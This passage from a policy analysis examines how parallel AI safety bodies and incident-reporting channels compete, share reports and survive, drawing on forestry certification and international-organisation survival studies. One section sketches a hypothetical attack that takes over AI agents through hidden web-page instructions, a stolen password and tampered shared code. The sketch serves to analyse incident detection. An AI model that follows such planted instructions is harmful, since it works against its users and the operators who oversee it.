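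These findings are evidence against a simple race to the bottom, but they also suggest how an industry-backed AI body could appear to match a stricter one. Both might have a rule on dangerous capabilities, but the stricter body might require a developer to delay a release when its model reached a threshold, while the industry-backed body might only require the developer to have a policy. A customer who compared only the topics each body covers would miss this difference.

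Judge-Lord and colleagues compared written rules and did not measure how well auditors enforced them. Both schemes might also have tightened their rules for another reason, such as growing public concern about forests. *A Multi-Level Approach for Assessing the Trends and Impacts* (Kadam, 2022) found positive associations between both schemes and environmental outcomes, with some constraints, but these associations might partly reflect which landowners sought certification.

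Even specialists have trouble keeping comparisons of competing standards current. The European Commission's *Promoting Closer to Nature Forestry in the EU through voluntary forest certification* (2025) assessed eight national PEFC standards alongside the FSC's, and five of the eight already had newer versions. AI standards may change faster, so somebody would have to pay for regular comparisons. It is also much harder for an outsider to see that an AI laboratory skipped a test than to visit a forest and see how much an owner has cut down.

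### Incident reports split between two bodies

If incident reports are split between two equally strict bodies, both could miss an attack that one body with all the reports would have recognised. Suppose an attacker finds a new way to take over AI agents and leaves four clues, each found by a different company: hidden instructions on a web page, a stolen password, an agent contacting an unfamiliar server, and altered code in a shared tool. If an analyst needs any three of the clues to recognise the attack, neither body would recognise it if each received only two.

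The first two companies report to the Frontier Model Forum's confidential channel, and the other two report to SAFE, the Open Secure AI Alliance's proposed incident exchange. Each body now has two clues, too few to recognise the attack, even though every company reported what it knew. If the bodies exchange their reports, both will have all four clues. Either body would also recognise the attack if it received just one clue from the other.

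If each of the four clues is equally likely to go to either body, six of the 16 possible distributions produce this even split, with two clues going to each. Both bodies would therefore miss the attack 37.5% of the time.

Amazon and Microsoft belong to both bodies, so they could sometimes fill the gap by combining clues from each. But if only SAFE's reviewers saw the raw reports, neither company would get the clues it needed from SAFE. Even a company that had all four clues might need permission to share the Forum's two with SAFE.

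### The case for duplication

A single body might overlook an attack, or keep quiet because an important member had been careless. Suppose a body that has enough clues fails to issue a warning 20% of the time for one of these reasons. A single body that received every report would then warn people 80% of the time. If two bodies each received every report and failed independently, both would fail 4% of the time, so at least one would issue a warning 96% of the time.

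If each clue went at random to just one of the two bodies, the chance of a warning would fall to 50%, because one of them would have enough clues 62.5% of the time and would issue a warning in 80% of those cases. A second body is therefore useful as a check only if it receives much of the same information as the first.

A second body also raises safety standards only if it wouldn't fail for the same reasons as the first. If Microsoft wanted to keep an incident quiet, it could press both bodies to stay silent. But SAFE's drafters want to publish recommendations after confidential review, so SAFE might release a lesson that the Forum's members had shared only among themselves. Independent reviewers would make such a release more likely.

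Reporting to two bodies also has drawbacks. Every additional recipient could leak details of an unfixed flaw, and a company that has to write two reports may put less effort into each. If the bodies don't label their reports consistently, analysts might count the same attack twice and think attacks are becoming more common.

It is unclear whether the Forum and the alliance have agreed to exchange reports. ITmedia's (2026) summary of the SAFE draft mentions no exchange, but a short account could easily omit one. A Forum member that had been attacked might receive a warning through SAFE's notices to affected parties, but the other members would learn of it only if that company told them.

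A limited agreement could solve much of the problem without giving both bodies every company's secrets. Each body could send the other a short description of a clue, with the company's name and any dangerous prompt removed. The recipient would ask for details only if the description matched something it already had. The bodies would need a common format and a shared reference number for each incident. They would also need permission from the companies that report to them, which would be easiest to get before an incident occurred.

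## How long parallel bodies last and how they end

Durability here means that a parallel body's work continues, whether or not the body still legally exists. For an AI safety body, that work is passing on warnings, maintaining tests or revising standards. A body can keep its website, charter and annual board meeting long after the work has stopped, and the work can continue elsewhere after the body has closed. An agreement to exchange incident reports, for example, is useful only while both bodies have somebody to read them.

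### Five outcomes

- Absorption. The founders join the established body and put their effort there. None of the four older cases ended this way. The nearest example in AI is Meta's entry into the Frontier Model Forum, though Meta did not have to leave the AI Alliance.
- Merger. The Open Software Foundation took in companies from the other Unix camp in 1994 and combined with X/Open two years later.
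- Replacement. WHATWG took over the HTML standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) in 2019.
- Lasting coexistence. PEFC has worked alongside the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) since 1999, and the SparkLink Alliance has worked alongside the Wi-Fi and Bluetooth bodies since 2020.
- Dormancy. The work stops, whether or not anybody formally closes the organisation. None of the older cases fits, probably because dormant bodies seldom become well known.

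China's three safety organisations and the two AI alliances have so far coexisted with the established bodies, but most are too new for this to mean much.

### Survival rates among international organisations

The best figures are for organisations set up by governments. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018), in *Death of international organizations*, traced 561 that were founded between 1815 and 2005. Each had at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets. She counted an organisation as dead if its members had ended it, another organisation had replaced or absorbed it, or it had been inactive for more than ten years. By 2015, 218 (39%) had died, at an average age of 23.

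In many of these cases, the work continued under another organisation. Successors replaced 61 of the organisations, as the United Nations replaced the League of Nations, and another 40 merged with or were absorbed by others. Members dissolved 58, let 48 lapse through inactivity and let four founding treaties expire. Only about a fifth of the original 561 therefore ended without another organisation formally taking over.

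Of the 561 organisations, 47 (about 8%) died within ten years of their founding. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni followed every organisation for at least ten years, so this share is a reasonable estimate of the chance that a new organisation will fail in its first decade. The same 47 make up 22% of the 218 deaths, but that figure overstates the risk because it leaves out the organisations that survived. The true chance may be a little higher than 8%, because an organisation that became inactive in 2008 had not been inactive for ten years by 2015 and so would not yet have counted as dead.

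Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, looked for organisations that still exist but achieve little. The sample was 70 international organisations that promoted free trade among their members between 1948 and 2013. Gray counted an organisation as alive in a given year if it held at least one meeting and its members traded with each other at least as much as their wealth, distance and other characteristics would predict. An organisation that still operated while its members traded less than predicted was a "zombie". An organisation counted as dead if the standard yearbook of international organisations omitted it or listed it as inactive. Across the period, about 52% were alive, 38% were zombies and 10% were dead.

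Gray's 10% is compatible with Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's 39% because Gray classified each organisation year by year. An organisation that worked for forty years and then closed counts as dead in Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's data, but adds forty living years to Gray's. Gray's method also allows for recovery. The Arab Maghreb Union, a North African trade organisation, stopped meeting in 1994 when Libya refused to take its turn in the presidency, and did not meet in full again until 2012.

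The zombie category depends heavily on trade, which staff can influence but not control. A recession could make a competent organisation look useless, and a boom could hide an incompetent one's failures. An AI safety body would need another measure of output, such as tests that developers actually run. Even if Gray's 38% is too high, it shows how misleading a list of existing organisations can be.

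Gray found that organisations were more likely to be alive if their staff could act independently of the member governments and if their headquarters were in a city where people wanted to work. Gray measured a city's appeal by the extra pay that the US State Department gives its employees for living in difficult places. CARICOM, the Caribbean trade organisation, is based in Georgetown, Guyana. A report it commissioned found that it struggled to fill senior posts and that young professionals stayed only long enough to improve their CVs. An AI safety body has a similar problem wherever its office is, because the laboratories compete for the same evaluators and can usually pay them more.

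### Evidence from technology consortia

Researchers know less about associations of companies. *Exploring standards consortium survival in high tech industries* (*Computer Standards & Interfaces*, 2017) calls the survival of standards consortia "largely understudied". *The Evolution of ICT Standards Consortia* (Pohlmann, 2014) followed information technology consortia over 15 years and linked their survival to their structures for coordinating members and how they defined their scope. This fits Gray's emphasis on an organisation's day-to-day running, but it does not show how many years a new AI alliance is likely to last.

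According to *Open Source Software Sustainability* (2022), developers abandon more than 80% of open-source projects. Yet *The Life and Death of Software Ecosystems* (2023) found no well-known open-source ecosystem (a group of related projects and their users) that everybody had abandoned. These findings can both be true because most projects never become well known. A new AI body should expect to last like a well-known ecosystem only once many people use its work.

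The findings about governments need adjusting before anyone applies them to companies. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni excluded organisations whose main members are not states, and informal groups with no headquarters or budget. A company can leave a body by not renewing its membership, whereas a state usually has to withdraw from a treaty. Companies also go bankrupt and buy each other. Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, for example, will put two of the Open Secure AI Alliance's main contributors under one owner.

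International organisations and AI bodies also face different shocks. International organisations closed much more often around the world wars, and 29% of those in existence ended during the 1940s. A new law or a collapse in AI investment might have a comparable effect on an AI body, but that is a guess. Ten years of inactivity is also far too long a test for dormancy in AI, where a set of evaluations can become obsolete within months. An AI safety body that released nothing and held no working meetings for a year could reasonably be called dormant.

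### What keeps a body working

People have a reason to keep a body going if they continue to need its work and nobody else does it, since they would otherwise have to do it themselves. Browser makers, for example, need WHATWG to keep the description of HTML current whenever they add a feature. But a successful product does not always protect the organisation that promoted it. Unix International closed even though AT&T's version of Unix had become a market standard, perhaps because AT&T itself developed and licensed the system.

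Independent funding helps a body survive the loss of a sponsor. Sematech, an American consortium for chip-manufacturing research, received roughly $100 million a year from the Department of Defense for two five-year periods. Its members paid 1% of their sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. *Between Promise and Performance* (2019) reports that the federal money ended in 1996 and that Sematech continued as a non-profit consortium. The members' fees may explain its survival, but Sematech also stopped excluding foreign companies that year, which gave it new sources of money.

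An older example also suggests that having its own sources of money helps a body last. The European Commission for the Control of the Danube collected dues from ships and could borrow from private lenders. It was one of only three of Europe's twelve regional organisations to survive the First World War, and it continued until 1939. Its control of an important waterway also protected it.

A body with several strong members is better able to survive losing one of them. Of the 47 international organisations that existed in 1914, those that survived the First World War averaged 14 members, and those that did not averaged seven. However, successful organisations attract members, so size may be a result of success as well as a cause. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found in *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* that one in six withdrawals was followed by the organisation's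 death. They argue that a single departure rarely kills an organisation, but several can, by removing much of its money and leadership. Unix International had ten large founding companies but still ended once leading companies in both camps wanted a common system.

A neutral host makes it easier for competitors to contribute, but many hosted projects fail. The Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, puts new projects through a trial period, after which they either graduate or retire. *Open Source Software Sustainability* compared the two groups and found that their contributors differed in how much they discussed governance and in how they worked together. Every project had the same host, so the host cannot explain why only some graduated.

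Members have a reason not to return to the established body while their grievance persists. The FSC made certification easier for small forests but still gave environmental and social groups equal standing with businesses, so Europe's small owners kept one of their reasons to prefer PEFC. SparkLink, however, grew even though Huawei was already back in the main wireless bodies. Commercial interest and government support can evidently sustain a body without a current exclusion.

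### Admitting the leading outsiders

Admitting a rival's leading members is usually the easiest and least expensive way for an established body to weaken it. Admission takes one decision and brings in additional fees. Changing the established body's rules would affect every existing member, copying the rival's services would cost money, and ignoring the rival might lead governments to consult both bodies.

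An established safety body can do a lot of damage to a parallel body by admitting a few of its members. In a hypothetical example, a parallel body has 20 members that each pay $150,000 toward its annual cost of $3 million. They produce 100 useful warnings a year, 60 of which come from three large companies. If those three leave for the established body, the other 17 members each pay about $176,000 for 40 warnings, and each member's cost per warning rises from $1,500 to about $4,400. The established body does this without admitting the smaller companies or addressing their complaints.

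Admitting a rival body's larger members to the established body weakens the rival only if those companies leave it or stop contributing to it. If they stay in both and continue to send warnings to both, the rival's smaller members lose nothing. The established body could require new members to leave the rival, but that would invite a complaint under competition law.

Some founders cannot be won over with a seat in the established body. The browser makers, for example, already belonged to the W3C. PEFC drew on a very large number of small owners, so admitting a few of the largest would have left most of the discontent unresolved. A seat also achieves little if the disputed policy stays the same, as the World Health Organization found with the Children's Vaccine Initiative. A sponsor may also gain something from the parallel body that the established one cannot offer.

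### Prospects for the two AI alliances

Meta joined the Forum, but this did not give IBM, which founded the AI Alliance with Meta, a substitute for the alliance's work on open models, chips and teaching. The AI Alliance is now probably at greater risk from another parallel body, a newer alliance, than from the Forum. IBM, Red Hat and Hugging Face helped to found both alliances, and each has a limited number of engineers to lend. If they move their security work to the newer alliance, the AI Alliance could continue with teaching and open models, or the two could merge.

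The Open Secure AI Alliance has two of the advantages described above: a neutral host, the Linux Foundation, and several strong members besides Nvidia, including Microsoft and Amazon. There is less evidence that anybody depends on it. Campus Technology's list of members' contributions includes Safetensors, Hugging Face's file format for model weights, and Hewlett Packard Enterprise's work on SPIFFE and SPIRE, which let programs prove their identity to each other. Developers used these tools before the alliance existed and could keep using them if it closed. SAFE would be harder to replace because its value would come from the reports members had sent to one place.

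The Forum looks unlikely to absorb the alliance. Microsoft and Amazon already belong to both bodies, and joining the Forum would not protect Nvidia's market for open models. Nvidia can also work with Anthropic, which is absent from the alliance, without joining the Forum. IT Brew's *What the latest alliance for open source AI means for cybersecurity* reports that Nvidia, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation take part in Project Glasswing, in which companies test what Anthropic's Mythos model can do for cybersecurity. Coexistence is therefore the most likely outcome over the next two years. The main danger is that the alliance keeps its many members while SAFE remains a draft.

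Members that joined the alliance mainly to oppose restrictions on open-weight models would also have less reason to stay if Congress ruled those restrictions out. Companies that use AI agents would still need to secure them, so the alliance's technical work could outlast its political campaign, though perhaps with fewer members paying for it.

### The departure and return of Nvidia's chief executive

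Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November 2026, after revelations about his private life that raised national security questions, and returned eleven days later. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’*, reports that the board voted unanimously to reinstate him and said input from the US government had made it confident that he posed no security risk. The Korea Times reports in *Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia, vows to be 'a better CEO'* (2026) that Nvidia's shares rose 31.5% that day and that his return revived questions about how much the company depends on him.

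Huang has been one of the best-known supporters of open models, so his absence may have tested whether the alliance depends on its sponsor. Nvidia's security work did not visibly stop. The company donated its OpenShell software the week he resigned and released Model Risk Bench eight days after he returned.

This is weak evidence of independence. Nvidia's staff had probably prepared both releases before Huang resigned, and eleven days is too short for a new chief executive to cancel a budget. Nvidia also remained a member throughout, so the alliance still had the company's money and engineers. Amanda Brock, who heads the industry group OpenUK, was worried about losing such support. After the resignation, she told ITPro that the open-source ecosystem needed Nvidia and other companies that benefit from it to keep funding it.

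The episode shows why the move to the Linux Foundation in September was useful. If Nvidia had still been running the alliance, members would have wondered who was in charge after Huang resigned. The foundation could keep admitting members and hosting the work whoever ran Nvidia, but it cannot make Nvidia's next chief executive pay for engineers.

Huang's return has not removed the risk. He owns about 3.6% of Nvidia and has no special voting shares, so he cannot outvote a board that wants to remove him. Lawmakers from both parties objected to his reinstatement, and The National described a "bruising hearing in Congress" in early December. This opposition could make Nvidia a less effective advocate for open models in Washington, whoever runs the company. The alliance would face a stronger test if Nvidia halved its contribution for a year and other members had to decide whether to make up the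 difference.

### Signs to watch until the end of 2028

| Sign | Good evidence of continued work | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Paid staff | The host employs a director and engineers | A sponsor lends staff it can recall |
| Releases by non-sponsors | Other members lead new tools and maintain them for at least a year | A member adds the alliance's name to a tool it already had |
| Incident reports handled | SAFE publishes how many reports it received and what members changed as a result | SAFE announces a reporting form |
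| Departures | The companies that contribute most renew their membership | Total membership rises |
| Citation by regulators | A regulator uses one of the alliance's tests in a rule or guidance | An official attends a meeting |

The first two signs, which are the most directly relevant to sponsor dependence, also apply to the AI Alliance, where the sponsors are IBM and Meta. If Nvidia's employees still write most of the Open Secure AI Alliance's code in 2028, the alliance will depend on Nvidia regardless of its charter.

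In a later policy brief for the United Nations University, Gray recommends judging an organisation's meetings and activities against its own past. The Open Secure AI Alliance grew so fast just after its launch that almost any later year will look slow by comparison, so its activity in 2027 would be a fairer baseline for judging 2028.

Incident reports need similar care, because a year with no reports to SAFE could mean that members had no serious incidents, but more likely means that their lawyers advised them to stay silent. If journalists or governments revealed incidents at member companies during the same year, that would settle the question. Companies can also leave without announcing it. One that has lost interest may stop sending engineers while its logo stays on the website.

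Citation by regulators will probably come last, since officials tend to wait until a test has some history, but it could do the most to keep a body going. If a government required suppliers to test their models against the risk list that Nvidia and Microsoft wrote, those suppliers would need somebody to keep the list up to date and would have a reason to pay for that work even if Nvidia stopped.
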